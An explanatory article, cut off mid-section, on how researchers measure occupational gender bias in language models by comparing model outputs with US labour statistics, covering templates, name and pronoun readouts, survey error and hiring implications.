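# Occupational gender bias in language models, measured against national labour statistics, and what it implies for hiring

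## What is being measured, and why labour statistics came into it

Occupational gender bias in a language model is a tendency to link certain jobs with women or with men when the text doesn't specify the worker's gender. Researchers measure it by having a model name or describe people in various jobs, then comparing the proportion who are women with official figures for the same jobs.

A researcher gives a model two unfinished sentences, "The name of the nurse is" and "The name of the plumber is", neither of which contains a clue to gender. The model completes each one, say, a hundred times, and the researcher counts how many of the first names are women's. That proportion is the *model female share* for the job. The fixed sentence with its slot for a job title is an *occupation template*. The part of the answer from which the researcher takes gender is the *gender readout*, which here is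 the first name (other studies use a pronoun or a whole story). The researcher compares the model female share with the *official female share*, the proportion of people employed in the job who are women according to a national statistics agency. For American plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, the official share was 3.1% in 2025, according to the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR) fact sheet *Numbers Matter Women Working in Construction in 2025* (2026). In nursing, women are the large majority.

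Language models tend to associate jobs with the gender one would guess. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), which covers prompts in Persian and English, the models strongly linked nurses with women's names and gave almost no women's names for plumbers. Whether that is a bad result depends on the benchmark. A *descriptive benchmark* scores a model by how closely it matches the official female share of each job, while a *parity benchmark* scores it by how close it comes to half women and half men in every job. A list of plumbers' names with no women is about three percentage points from the female share of American plumbers and fifty points from an equal split, so no model can do well on both benchmarks for a job like plumbing. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024) compared four commercial models of the time with both the official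 shares and an equal split.

### What a language model does with an unfinished sentence

A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. After "The name of the nurse is", it might give "Maria" a probability of 4%, "Sarah" 3% and "David" 0.5%, with the rest spread over thousands of other continuations (these figures are invented). Software then picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. One answer shows very little, because the same model might produce "Sarah" on one run and "David" on the next, so researchers repeat the prompt many times or read the probabilities directly.

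The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. If "she" follows "the nurse" more often than "he" does in that text, "she" is the better prediction, so nobody has to enter a rule that nurses are women.

A model at this stage, called a *base model*, continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. The further training that turns it into an assistant is called *post-training*. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) studies OLMo 3, a model family whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases a copy of the model after every training stage. The first post-training stage fine-tunes the base model on about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses. The second trains it on pairs of answers, one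 preferred to the other. The last rewards it for solving tasks whose solutions a program can check.

A bias result for a base model is weak evidence about the assistant an employer would use, because a base model needs a different prompt and post-training changes the answers. Gadhia and colleagues gave their base model a self-description that broke off at the opening of a story, and gave the later versions an instruction to write a narrative of at most 300 words. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) found that instruction-trained versions of an earlier OLMo model underrepresented women less than the base model did, but the stereotyped pattern across jobs persisted.

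### A fact about the workforce and a belief about jobs

*Occupational segregation* is the uneven spread of women and men across occupations in the workforce, and statistics agencies measure it. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), 20.0% of employed women and 13.2% of employed men worked in service occupations in 2024, while 30.3% of women and 20.0% of men worked in professional and related occupations. Most of the unevenness lies within these broad groups. In the American data that Döll and colleagues used, women were 93.8% of childcare workers, 92.1% of hairdressers, 50.8% of bartenders, 48.5% of photographers and 2.9% of electricians.

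A stereotype is a belief about who belongs in a job. People form such beliefs long before they could know any labour statistics. Children as young as two and a half already distinguish stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations, according to research that Wössner (2026) reviews for science teachers in *Does language and consequently LLMs amplify gender stereotypes?* Holding a stereotype is different from knowing who does the job. Someone can know that three plumbers in a hundred are women and still think women are perfectly suited to plumbing. People can also believe a job is more male than it is, or keep believing it is male after the workforce has changed.

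In a language model, facts about who does a job are hard to separate from stereotypes about who does it. A high probability of "Mike" after "the name of the plumber is" could come from either or both, because the model's training text includes reports about actual plumbers, most of whom are men, as well as novels, jokes and advertisements whose writers assumed a plumber would be a man.

### Two kinds of harm

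*Representational harm* comes from depicting a group in a stereotyped or demeaning way. *Allocative harm* comes from withholding a job, pay or another opportunity from members of a group. Döll and colleagues give the example of a recruitment algorithm that disadvantages some demographic groups as allocative harm.

A model that writes a hundred stories about plumbers and makes every plumber a man may do the first kind of harm, but no applicant directly loses anything. If a company gives the same model forty applications for a plumbing job and asks for the best five, the output decides who gets an interview. If the model's association of plumbers with men also pushes an applicant called Maria down the list, she loses a chance at the job because of the stereotype. *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, by Kirk, Jun and colleagues, says that the first kind of harm may lead to the second in this way.

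Associations found with occupation templates may not carry over to hiring, because the two tasks differ. A template specifies the job and leaves the gender open, while a screening tool assesses a particular person, usually with a name and a work history. A model could show a strong association in the first task but make little use of it in the second, where it has far more information. It could also have been trained against favouring men in anything that looks like hiring. Early results are mixed. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), two models asked to recommend a hire for a nursing job chose women's names at least 99.8% of the time, which looks like the template result. But Wössner cites work in which a model may prefer the female candidate and still suggest a lower salary for her.

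Whatever the experiments find, even a perfect match with the official female share would not qualify a language model to choose employees. An employer cannot tell whether an applicant named Maria can fit a boiler from the fact that 3.1% of plumbers are women.

### How labour statistics came in

The comparison with official figures is older than today's chatbots. It began with *word vectors* (also called word embeddings), which are lists of numbers that represent words. An algorithm records which words occur near each other in a large body of text, then places words with similar surroundings close together in a space of about 300 dimensions. Word vectors can't generate sentences, so researchers could only measure how close words are to each other, for instance whether "nurse" is closer to "woman" or to "man".

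*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) used crowd workers to judge whether analogies drawn from word vectors trained on Google News reflected gender stereotypes, and the workers judged that many did. Bolukbasi and colleagues also raised the concern about allocation at this early stage, though only through a hypothetical application in which the vectors would make it harder for women to gain recognition as computer scientists.

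Labour statistics entered with Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, a paper published in 2017. They used ready-made vectors built from 840 billion words of web text, and for each of 50 occupation words $w$ they computed a score:

$$s(w) = \frac{\text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)}{\text{std-dev}_{x \in A \cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

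Here $A$ is a set of female words, $B$ is a set of male words, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way. A positive score means that the occupation word lies nearer to the female words, and the division puts all occupations on a common scale. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015, as published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. One could therefore have ranked the 50 occupations fairly well by their share of women using the vectors alone.

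Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) took this as evidence that some of what looks like bias in text is "veridical", meaning that it reflects how things are. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Narayanan argued that some biases are prejudices and others are facts about the world, including facts that reflect past injustice, and that an algorithm has no good way of telling them apart. He therefore advised controlling whether and how a system acts on these associations rather than removing them from the vectors, which would damage the vectors' meaning. In the first comment under the post, Hal Daumé III objected that doctors often being men is a correlation and hardly part of what "doctor" means. The objection seems right about ordinary meaning, but it doesn't undermine the practical advice, since a system can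 misuse a correlation as easily as a meaning.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison back through the twentieth century. They scored each occupation word by the difference between its average distance from words for women and its average distance from words for men. In vectors from Google News, the workforce figures for 2015 accounted for about half of the variation in these scores (r² = 0.499), and jobs with roughly equal numbers of women and men scored near zero. They then compared separate vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990 with census data. The association was significant in every decade, though sometimes much weaker, and in these older texts even evenly mixed jobs lay closer to the words for men.

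Garg and colleagues also compared how closely the vectors followed workforce figures and stereotypes, using American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was. The ratings accounted for 65.5% of the variation in the vectors, and the workforce figures for 45.2%. Jobs that the vectors made more female than their workforce share would predict also tended to be rated more female than that share would predict (the correlation between the two sets of deviations was 0.81). In the preprint, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) put both predictors into one regression; the ratings still predicted the vectors, but the workforce share no longer did so significantly.

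This is probably the most important early result for interpreting a correlation with labour statistics. It suggests that text reflects people's beliefs about who does which jobs, and that it matches official figures largely because those beliefs are roughly accurate. The crowd workers may not represent the American population, though, and when two predictors overlap as much as these do, a regression can easily attribute the effect of both to one. Even so, a high correlation with the official female share does not show that a model has learned the facts without the stereotypes.

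Later researchers made the same comparison with models that write text. In *Hi, my name is Martha* (2021), chat models held conversations with themselves after one speaker had introduced itself by name. The occupations mentioned tended to follow the gender makeup of the American workforce, with plumbers and electricians appearing more often after men's names. Kirk and colleagues compared the jobs that the text generator GPT-2 gave to women and men with US labour data. When a model writes names or pronouns, researchers can calculate the percentage that are female and subtract the official female share of the occupation. They can't do this with word vectors, whose scores have no natural unit and can show only that they rise with workforce shares.

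That subtraction made it easy to treat the official figure as the right answer. Garg and colleagues had used it as an outside check on whether vectors tracked anything real in society, and nobody proposed that vectors *ought* to match it. Gadhia and colleagues still state that they use the American figures as a reference point, not as a target for models.

Caliskan and colleagues used "stereotyped" only for biases from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and "prejudiced" only for actions based on those biases. They warned that résumé screening might turn stereotype into prejudice, but did not test a screening system. Three questions remain. What does a model female share show, given that the wording of the prompt, the choice of official figure and the stage of training can all affect the comparison? Does it predict how the same model treats real applicants? And what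 should an employer do when considering such a model for selecting candidates, since the employer will have to answer for the model's decisions even if nobody can trace them to a stereotype?

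## How a prompt is turned into a share of women, and how far the wording decides the answer

To measure the share of women a model assigns to each occupation, a researcher chooses occupations, writes prompt templates, runs the model on every pairing of the two, reads a gender from each answer and averages over the templates. Each step allows several defensible choices, and some of these choices change the result more than switching to another company's model does.

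The choice of occupations limits what the result can show. Döll and colleagues picked 45 jobs, ranging from heavily male through mixed to heavily female. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2025) built its OccuGender benchmark from 20 of the most female and 20 of the most male jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2021. Such a list is good for detecting stereotypes, but it leaves out mixed jobs like bartending, where a model that always writes "he" would be wrong for half the workers.

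Chen and colleagues pair every job with each of 50 templates, because a sentence written for one particular stereotype may contain a clue of its own. They give an example from StereoSet, an older benchmark, in which the sentence mentions facing "the boys club". A model that expects a woman in that sentence may be responding to the club and not to the trait under test. If every job appears in every template, a clue like this affects all the jobs, so it can't easily explain a difference between them. The estimate for a job is then the plain average:

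$$P(\text{gender}\mid\text{job})\approx\frac{1}{50}\sum_{t=1}^{50}P(\text{gender}\mid\text{job},\ \text{template } t)$$

This protects the comparison between plumbers and nurses from the effects of wording, but it protects the level of each figure much less, and researchers compare that level with the official female share. Chen and colleagues noticed that active-voice wordings, such as "he/she/they gave me suggestions", often produced male pronouns, which could override or amplify the effect of the job. If many of the 50 templates do this, the average will also be skewed towards men.

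A researcher can either read the model's probabilities directly or collect its written answers. Written answers depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. Döll and colleagues set it almost to zero, so the model nearly always gave its top choice. At that setting, a model that gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40% writes "he" nearly every time, as does a model that gives "he" 99%. They ran each sentence five times, but mainly the order of the options changed between runs, so their 100 answers per job are closer to 20 separate observations. They suggested that later work look at the probabilities, since a 60–40 split is a much weaker bias than a 90–10 split.

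### Reading gender from first names

When the gender readout is a first name, the model female share for an occupation $o$ is

$$F(o)=\frac{\sum_{n}P(n\mid o)\,s(n)}{\sum_{n}P(n\mid o)}$$

Here $P(n\mid o)$ is the probability that the model continues the template with the name $n$, and $s(n)$ is the proportion of people with that name who are female in birth records. The numerator is the total probability assigned to women, and the denominator is the total probability of all the names counted. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) weights names by gender share in this way. When answers are sampled, each name's count replaces its probability.

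Suppose the template is "The name of the bartender is" and the researcher counts five names. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Name | Probability | Female share of bearers | Probability × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.030 | 1.00 | 0.030 |
| Sarah | 0.015 | 1.00 | 0.015 |
| Jordan | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| David | 0.020 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Mike | 0.015 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Total | 0.100 | | 0.051 |

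The model female share is 0.051 divided by 0.100, or 51%. The five names cover only a tenth of the model's probability, so the share could be different in the other nine tenths. A real study needs a list of hundreds or thousands of names.

The share of women depends on how the researcher counts Jordan, a unisex name. If every name gets a single label, Jordan counts as male and the share falls to 45%. Splitting unisex names evenly between women and men gives 55%, and leaving Jordan out gives 56%. The results differ by up to eleven points for the same model output.

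Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, describe problems with both common shortcuts. Labelling everyone who shares a name with the majority gender for that name creates systematic error, because everyone in the minority is mislabelled. Excluding uninformative names changes the makeup of the data. Keeping the fraction, as the formula does, avoids both problems. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, also recommend continuous values over hard labels, because they give group estimates closer to those from self-reported data. This benefit depends on the fractions being right for the people being studied.

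Researchers who do use labels disagree about which names count as neutral. First names fall along a spectrum, which *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) illustrates with Patrick, Pat and Patricia. Döll and colleagues treated a name as unisex if less than 95% of its bearers had the same gender. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) called a name neutral if girls and boys each made up at least 10% of the babies given it in a particular year. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) allowed a neutral name a split of up to 75 to 25. A name with 92% female bearers is therefore unisex by the first rule but female by the second. One with 80% is neutral by the first two rules but not by the third.

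Döll and colleagues counted half of the unisex names as female and half as male, which can also hide a model's behaviour. When they asked GPT-4o for the names of designers, 66% of the names were unisex, so the female share had to fall between 33% and 67% whatever the other names were. They note that the even split may also undercount women, because these names are more common among women than men.

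The gender associated with a name in birth records can depend on the country and period. Gautam and colleagues point out that Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Dong and Wang mention that "Juan" is a man's name among Spanish speakers but also the romanised spelling of a common feminine Chinese character. In the American records that You and colleagues used, Victory was a male name in 1933, a female name in 2000 and neutral by 2016. A researcher who uses recent birth records to classify the names a model generates for sixty-year-old plumbers may therefore misclassify some of those names.

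Commercial name-to-gender tools have the same problems, and their accuracy varies with the language. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* ran every generated name through Genderize.io and Namsor, which disagreed on 13.16% of the Persian names and 3.48% of the English ones. A manual check of 200 Persian names found Genderize.io right on 95% and Namsor on 86%. Errors can be far larger. Gautam and colleagues cite a test that compared the output of gender and race tools with self-reports from nearly 20,000 social science authors and found overall error rates from 4.6% to 86%.

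Using another language model to label the names does not solve the problem, at least on the evidence from 2024. You et al. asked several models to sort American first names into male, female and neutral. GPT-3.5 correctly labelled more than 90% of the male and female names but only 16% of the neutral ones. Llama 2 identified nearly all the neutral names, but only because it called almost every name neutral.

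Language models produce *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a rare name may take several. The probability of the whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the first token has a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.4, the name has a probability of 0.04. Using only the first token is quicker, but a token such as "Mar" could begin either Maria or Mark. Drechsel and Herbold had the same problem with words for race and religion, and counted a first token only if it made up at least half of the word.

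Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exposing the Unsaid* that multiplying the probabilities of a word's pieces makes long words look artificially improbable. Their tool, which draws hundreds of a model's answers as a branching diagram, uses the geometric mean of those probabilities instead, which would be 0.2 in the example above. That is reasonable for a diagram but would be a mistake in calculating a share of women, because the model writes the name only 4% of the time, and the geometric mean would give extra weight to any name that is split into pieces.

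Dong and Wang consider every prediction of a real person's gender illegitimate to some degree, because it overrides the person's own account of their gender, though they think it can still yield valid measurements of discrimination. An invented plumber called Mike has no gender identity, so the researcher measures the gender a reader would probably perceive from the name, using birth records as a proxy for that perception. Dong and Wang point out that perceived gender is also the relevant aspect of gender when someone screens a résumé, and they suggest surveying recruiters about how they perceive names.

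### Pronouns, stories and missing answers

Pronouns avoid most of these difficulties. There are few of them, each is usually a single token, and their gender doesn't vary between countries as that of some names does. But some languages, such as Persian, have no gendered pronouns, which is one reason the study of Persian prompts used names.

The main problem is "they". Döll and colleagues ruled it out by telling the models to choose a gendered pronoun, so their results can't show how often a model would have left the gender open. Chen and colleagues count it. For each prompt $x$ they list the possible answers that indicate a woman, multiply the token probabilities within each answer, and add up the results:

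$$P_f=\sum_{i}\prod_{k}P\left(c^{(i)}_k\mid x,\,c^{(i)}_{<k}\right)$$

Here $c^{(i)}_k$ is the $k$-th token of the $i$-th answer. They do the same for answers that indicate a man ($P_m$) and for a third group they call "diverse" ($P_d$), which covers both non-binary answers and "they". The figure they report for women is a ratio:

$$\tilde P_f=\frac{P_f}{P_m+P_f+P_d}$$

How accurate a model looks can depend on whether "they" is counted in the total. On OccuGender's indirect prompts about female-dominated jobs, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, averaged 75.0% female, 9.2% male and 15.8% diverse ("they"). Women made up 89.2% of the workers in those jobs on average, so the model's female share is about 14 points too low when "they" is included. If "they" is dropped and the rest rescaled, the female share becomes 89.1%, within 0.1 points of the labour figure. Both calculations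 are valid, but the first measures how often the model writes about a woman, while the second measures how often it does so when it uses a binary gender.

In their experiments for *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found an explicit gender in only 1.5% of the continuations after a singular "they", so reading further rarely revealed the gender. The third category is also narrow in practice. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compared the pronouns of 22 models across 40 occupations, and none used a neopronoun such as "xe" unprompted.

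Asking for a story gives the model more freedom than asking it to fill in a blank. Gadhia and colleagues, for example, had OLMo 3 write short narratives and used a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to label the characters' gender. The model can take several sentences to establish who the worker is, and the prompt doesn't have to mention gender. But a story may include a nurse, a patient and a doctor, so the classifier has to find the right person before it can assign a gender. If the text never gives the gender of Jordan the nurse, a classifier that is itself a language model may well label Jordan a woman because of the job. The researcher would then be measuring the classifier's stereotype along with that of the model that wrote the story.

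Some answers give no gender because the model refuses, explains that anyone can be a plumber, or misunderstands the prompt. When Döll and colleagues asked PaLM 2, a Google model, for the first names of cooks, it returned "Chef", "Baker" and "Saucier", so they dropped that occupation for that model. In the Persian study, the researchers retried up to twice when a model gave no valid name, but Qwen QwQ 32B still produced only 9,407 names from 9,600 prompts. This 2% loss is harmless if it is spread evenly across occupations, but if the 193 missing names were concentrated in two occupations with 100 prompts each, those occupations would have almost no data.

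OccuGender's ratio has a similar limitation. It divides by the total probability of the listed answers, so it gives the same result whether those answers make up 90% or 2% of what the model would write. A model that nearly always declines to guess would still get a female share, based only on the rare occasions when it does guess. Publishing the total next to the ratio would solve this.

### From job to gender, or from gender to job

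All the prompts so far give the model a job and look at gender, which estimates $P(\text{female}\mid\text{job})$. Kirk and colleagues did the reverse with GPT-2, looking at the jobs it gave to women and men. For women, this estimates $P(\text{job}\mid\text{female})$. The two probabilities are easy to confuse, but they can be very different. For example, the share of nurses who are women is much larger than the share of women who are nurses.

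Chen and colleagues chose the first direction because gender can be identified from a short list of pronouns. A model can say that a man was a soldier in many ways ("he served in the military", "he fought as a soldier"), and a researcher who searches for one phrase will miss the others. The official female share is also calculated in the first direction, so it can be compared with the model's share without conversion.

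If the data run from gender to job, Bayes' rule converts them:

$$P(f\mid j)=\frac{P(j\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(j\mid f)\,P(f)+P(j\mid m)\,P(m)}$$

Here $j$ is the job, $f$ female and $m$ male. Suppose a model continues "The woman worked as a" with "nurse" 4% of the time, and "The man worked as a" with "nurse" 0.5% of the time (invented figures again). If the researcher weights women and men equally, the female share of the model's nurses is 4 divided by 4.5, or 89%. If women are 30% of the people the model writes about, the share drops to 77%. The researcher can't get this weight from the prompts, because the researcher decided how many of them would mention a woman.

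The converted figure may not match the one the same model gives when asked directly. Bayes' rule applies to probabilities that are consistent with each other, and a language model's answers to two differently worded prompts may not be.

The same rule shows a weakness in the names formula, which treats a plumber called Jordan as a random Jordan from the birth records, 30% of whom were female in the invented example. If the workforce has equal numbers of women and men, 3.1% of plumbers are women, as in the official statistics, and name and job have no other link, the chance that a plumber called Jordan is a woman is about 1.4%. The formula would therefore slightly overstate the share of women even for a model that reproduced the first names of American plumbers perfectly. For nurses, it would understate the share. Using fixed birth-record shares moves the estimate for every occupation towards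 the middle, and the effect grows with the number of unisex names.

The job mentioned alongside a name affects whether a model treats the name as more female or more male. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) examined four open models, using pairs of words such as "she" and "he" to find a direction in each model's internal numbers that separates female from male, and then placed 470 first names along it. The positions broadly followed the names' female shares in American records, but "nurse" nearby shifted a name towards the female end, and "comedian" shifted it towards the male end. So a researcher who wants to know which gender a model associates with "Jordan" in a given prompt would do better to ask for a pronoun as well than to rely on birth records alone.

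An and colleagues also tested the reverse task, which is closer to what a screening tool does. They swapped the names in short biographies and asked the models for the person's occupation. The models were better at recognising a gender-skewed job when the name matched the job's majority gender.

### One model, four methods

Döll and colleagues show most clearly that the method can matter more than the model. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, PaLM 2 Text Bison and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all long superseded, on 45 occupations. To test pronouns, they wrote 20 general sentences, such as one about a worker complimented for a friendly manner, and inserted every job into every sentence. They presented the resulting 900 combinations in three ways.

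In the *masked* version, the model filled in a missing pronoun. In *sentence completion*, the sentence stopped just before the pronoun and the model supplied the next word. In the *unmasked* version, the model saw two complete sentences, one with a male pronoun and one with a female pronoun, and chose the one more likely to occur in a typical scenario. The fourth method instead asked the model ten times for ten possible first names for a person doing the job.

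For each model and method, they fitted a straight line that predicts the model's female share from the official American share. A perfect match would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope near 0 would mean that the model's share hardly changes with the official share. The last two columns below show the female share that the fitted lines predict for GPT-4o in a job where 5% of workers are women and in one where 90% are.

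| Method | Slopes, four models | Intercepts, four models | GPT-4o, job with 5% women | GPT-4o, job with 90% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked pronoun | 0.74 to 0.99 | −0.17 to −0.10 | below 0% | 76% |
| Sentence completion | 0.69 to 0.90 | −0.14 to 0.03 | 6% | 71% |
| Choice of two sentences | 0.33 to 0.49 | 0.52 to 0.69 | 70% | 98% |
| List of ten names | 0.35 to 0.59 | 0.14 to 0.25 | 21% | 51% |

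The "below 0%" figure comes from fitting a straight line to percentages and can be read as no women at all. The same model, asked about the same male-dominated job, therefore makes the worker a woman between 0% and 70% of the time, depending on the method. Changing the model while keeping the method moves the figure for such a job by at most 17 points. Someone who tested GPT-4o only with sentence completion would conclude that it mirrors the workforce fairly closely, but someone who showed it pairs of sentences would conclude that it strongly favours women.

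Döll and colleagues suggest that sentence completion follows the workforce most closely because the model has to predict the next word, as it did in training. When the models chose between two sentences, they saw both pronouns, and gender was the only difference between the options. All four then leaned towards "her". Post-training had probably taught them to avoid the male default when a question is so obviously about gender, but the experiment can't confirm this. The near-zero temperature widens the gap between the methods, because a model with even a slight preference for one pronoun then chooses it every time.

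The results for names have a simpler explanation. People who write lists of example names tend to mix women's and men's names, so after "Emily" in a list of ten, another woman's name is a less natural choice than it would be in a fresh answer. The sample answer that Döll and colleagues print for a cashier alternates strictly between women's and men's names: Emily, John, Sarah, Michael, Jessica, Carlos, Aisha, David, Linda, Samuel. They describe the name results as more balanced and "politically correct", and they attribute the smaller errors partly to collecting ten names per request.

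That balance may come from asking for names in a list, so it is not good evidence that names reveal less bias than pronouns. The Persian study asked for one name at a time, a hundred times per profession, and its models gave almost no women's names for plumbers. We would expect this contrast if the list format produced the balance, although the two studies also used different models. The ten names in a list are also not independent of each other, so a sample of 100 names drawn from lists is less informative than 100 separate answers.

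### What the template contributes by itself

Some of what a template measures has nothing to do with the job. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun, 2022) tested four sizes of GPT-2 with 17 short templates, such as "The metalsmith said that", and measured the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Replacing the job with "person" reduced the average gap in the small version of GPT-2 only from 0.164 to 0.126. About three quarters of the apparent occupational bias therefore came from the model's general tendency to continue such sentences with "he".

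As a control, any study could also run each template with "person" in place of the job and report the result next to the figures for the jobs. If the model writes "she" 30% of the time for a person and 10% for a plumber, the plumber figure is 40 points below an equal split. The template accounts for 20 of those points and the job for the other 20.

The choice of verb also matters. Averaged over all professions, "he" was about four times as likely as "she" after "drove because" but only one and a half times as likely after "cried because". The female share of the two pronouns is therefore roughly 20% with the first template and 40% with the second. The templates contain a stereotype about driving and crying, which a researcher could easily mistake for one about jobs.

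Alnegheimish and colleagues also report that templates ending in "because" show more bias than those ending in "that". The difference comes partly from measuring bias as the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she". With the verb "yelled", replacing "that" with "because" raises the gap from 0.100 to 0.136, but "he" remains a little over twice as likely as "she". Both pronouns are more probable after "because", which widens the gap without changing the share of women.

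The same caution applies to their main comparison, between templates and sentences adapted from Wikipedia that describe what a worker does, for example that a silversmith crafts objects from silver. The gap was 0.04 to 0.06 with the Wikipedia sentences and 0.14 to 0.18 with the templates. Some of the difference may be real, since a longer sentence gives the model more information than a job title alone. But many of the adapted sentences end in "where", after which a pronoun is a less likely next word. When both pronouns have a low probability, the gap between them is small even if one is many times more likely than the other. Alnegheimish and colleagues warn against arguing that one evaluation is more accurate than the other.

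GPT-2 had no post-training. Newer assistants may also answer differently when a prompt looks like a bias test. Gao and Kreiss examined this in six open models, using physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache in place of jobs. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. One version asked for the first "word" that comes to mind, and another for the first "gendered pronoun". They measured the effect by adding up the sizes of the changes in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" and halving the sum, which gives 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the answers have nothing in common.

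Changing the framing moved about half of the pronoun probability in most models (an average of about 0.5). Mentioning gender generally had more effect than adding an instruction, although it hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B. "He" consistently became less likely and "they" more likely, while the change in "she" varied by model. The shifts were larger in written answers than in the probabilities, for the same reason that a near-zero temperature exaggerates them. Gao and Kreiss also reworded two published gender-bias benchmarks to make gender more prominent, and the bias scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed.

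The manipulation is obvious, since a prompt that asks for a gendered pronoun makes a different request from one that asks for a word, and a model that answered both alike would be ignoring the question. The results could also occur without a model detecting that it is being tested. Gao and Kreiss think it is enough that fairness tests have a recognisable style and that training associates this style with neutral answers. It is not yet known whether the effect is as large for occupations.

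Half of OccuGender's prompt templates are direct questions about a worker's gender, and the other half are indirect, such as a request to talk about the last time the model met someone in that job. For male-dominated jobs, where women were 5.6% of workers on average, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct gave women 0.1% of the probability when asked directly and 10.7% when asked indirectly. Llama-2-7B, a base model, gave them 25.7% when asked directly and 6.8% when asked indirectly. The effect of wording therefore differs between models, so subtracting a constant can't correct for it, and it can change which of two models looks more stereotyped. Gao and Kreiss recommend using varied prompts and publishing the range of results alongside the average.

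## What the official figures count, and how a model is scored against them

A model's female share measures bias only when it is compared with a reference figure. Most English-language studies take that figure from a single table, published every year by the BLS, which gives the number of people employed in each detailed occupation in the United States and the percentage who are women. In the newest edition, for 2025, women were 47.1% of 163.5 million employed people, 3.1% of carpenters and 87.3% of registered nurses. These figures are survey estimates, so they are less exact than the decimals suggest, and they describe a particular group of people.

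### How the survey works

The table draws on a monthly household survey that also supplies the national unemployment rate. The Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), as the BLS's *Current Population Survey* explains. Interviewers contact about 60,000 households each month, according to the BLS's *Reliability of Current Population Survey estimates*. Each worker counts once, under their main job. Statisticians then weight the answers so that the sample matches independent estimates of the civilian population aged 16 and over, as the BLS's *Technical Documentation* describes. Because the survey covers only civilians, a researcher who puts "soldier" into an occupation template will find no official share for comparison.

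The 2025 annual averages cover only eleven months because the federal government shutdown stopped data collection in October, and the BLS warns that they are not strictly comparable with other years. The gap should make little difference to a share that hardly changes from month to month, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating a small change between 2024 and 2025 as a trend.

Sampling error is a bigger problem, at least for small occupations. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so each household contacted stands for about 2,200. The table's 121,000 brickmasons, blockmasons and stonemasons therefore correspond to about 55 people in a month's sample, even if every household answers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives this formula for the standard error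 of a percentage:

$$\text{se}=f\sqrt{\frac{\alpha+\beta y}{y}\;p\,(100-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the percentage of women and $y$ is the number of people in the occupation. The BLS estimates the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for different kinds of figures, and $f$ converts a monthly error into one for an annual average. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

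If $\alpha$ is 2,500, $\beta$ is zero and $f$ is one half (invented values to illustrate the pattern), the interval for the 3.5 million registered nurses is 87.3% plus or minus 0.7 points. For the 57,000 judges, magistrates and other judicial workers, it is 50.5% plus or minus 8.6 points. If a model makes 45% of judges women, its figure is within that interval, so this table can't show that it is too low.

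The standard error formula is unreliable when $p$ is 0 or 100. The 2025 table gives the share of women as 0.0% for brickmasons and 100.0% for skincare specialists. The formula gives both figures a standard error of zero, which implies certainty, but they mean only that interviewers found no women, or no men, in a small sample. A model that makes 2% of brickmasons women would be scored as two points off, though its figure is quite possibly closer to the true share than the table's.

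The BLS prints a dash instead of a percentage for occupations with fewer than 50,000 people. Actors, economists, mathematicians and fashion designers fall below that threshold. A researcher who wants to include them has to use a broader category, an older table or another source.

The share of women in larger occupations can also change more than one might expect. Women were 50.8% of bartenders in the American figures that Döll and colleagues used, and they are 57.2% in the 2025 table. The difference may be partly real change and partly chance. Either way, an unchanged model that matched the earlier figure exactly would now be about six points off.

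Surveying more households would not remove every error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that some people misunderstand a question or answer for a relative whose work they don't know well, and that households that don't respond may differ from those that do.

### Matching a job title to an official category

Templates use everyday words like "scientist", while the table has rows like "Cement masons, concrete finishers, and terrazzo workers", so researchers have to decide which row matches each word. The choice is easy for carpenters but can change the result for vaguer titles.

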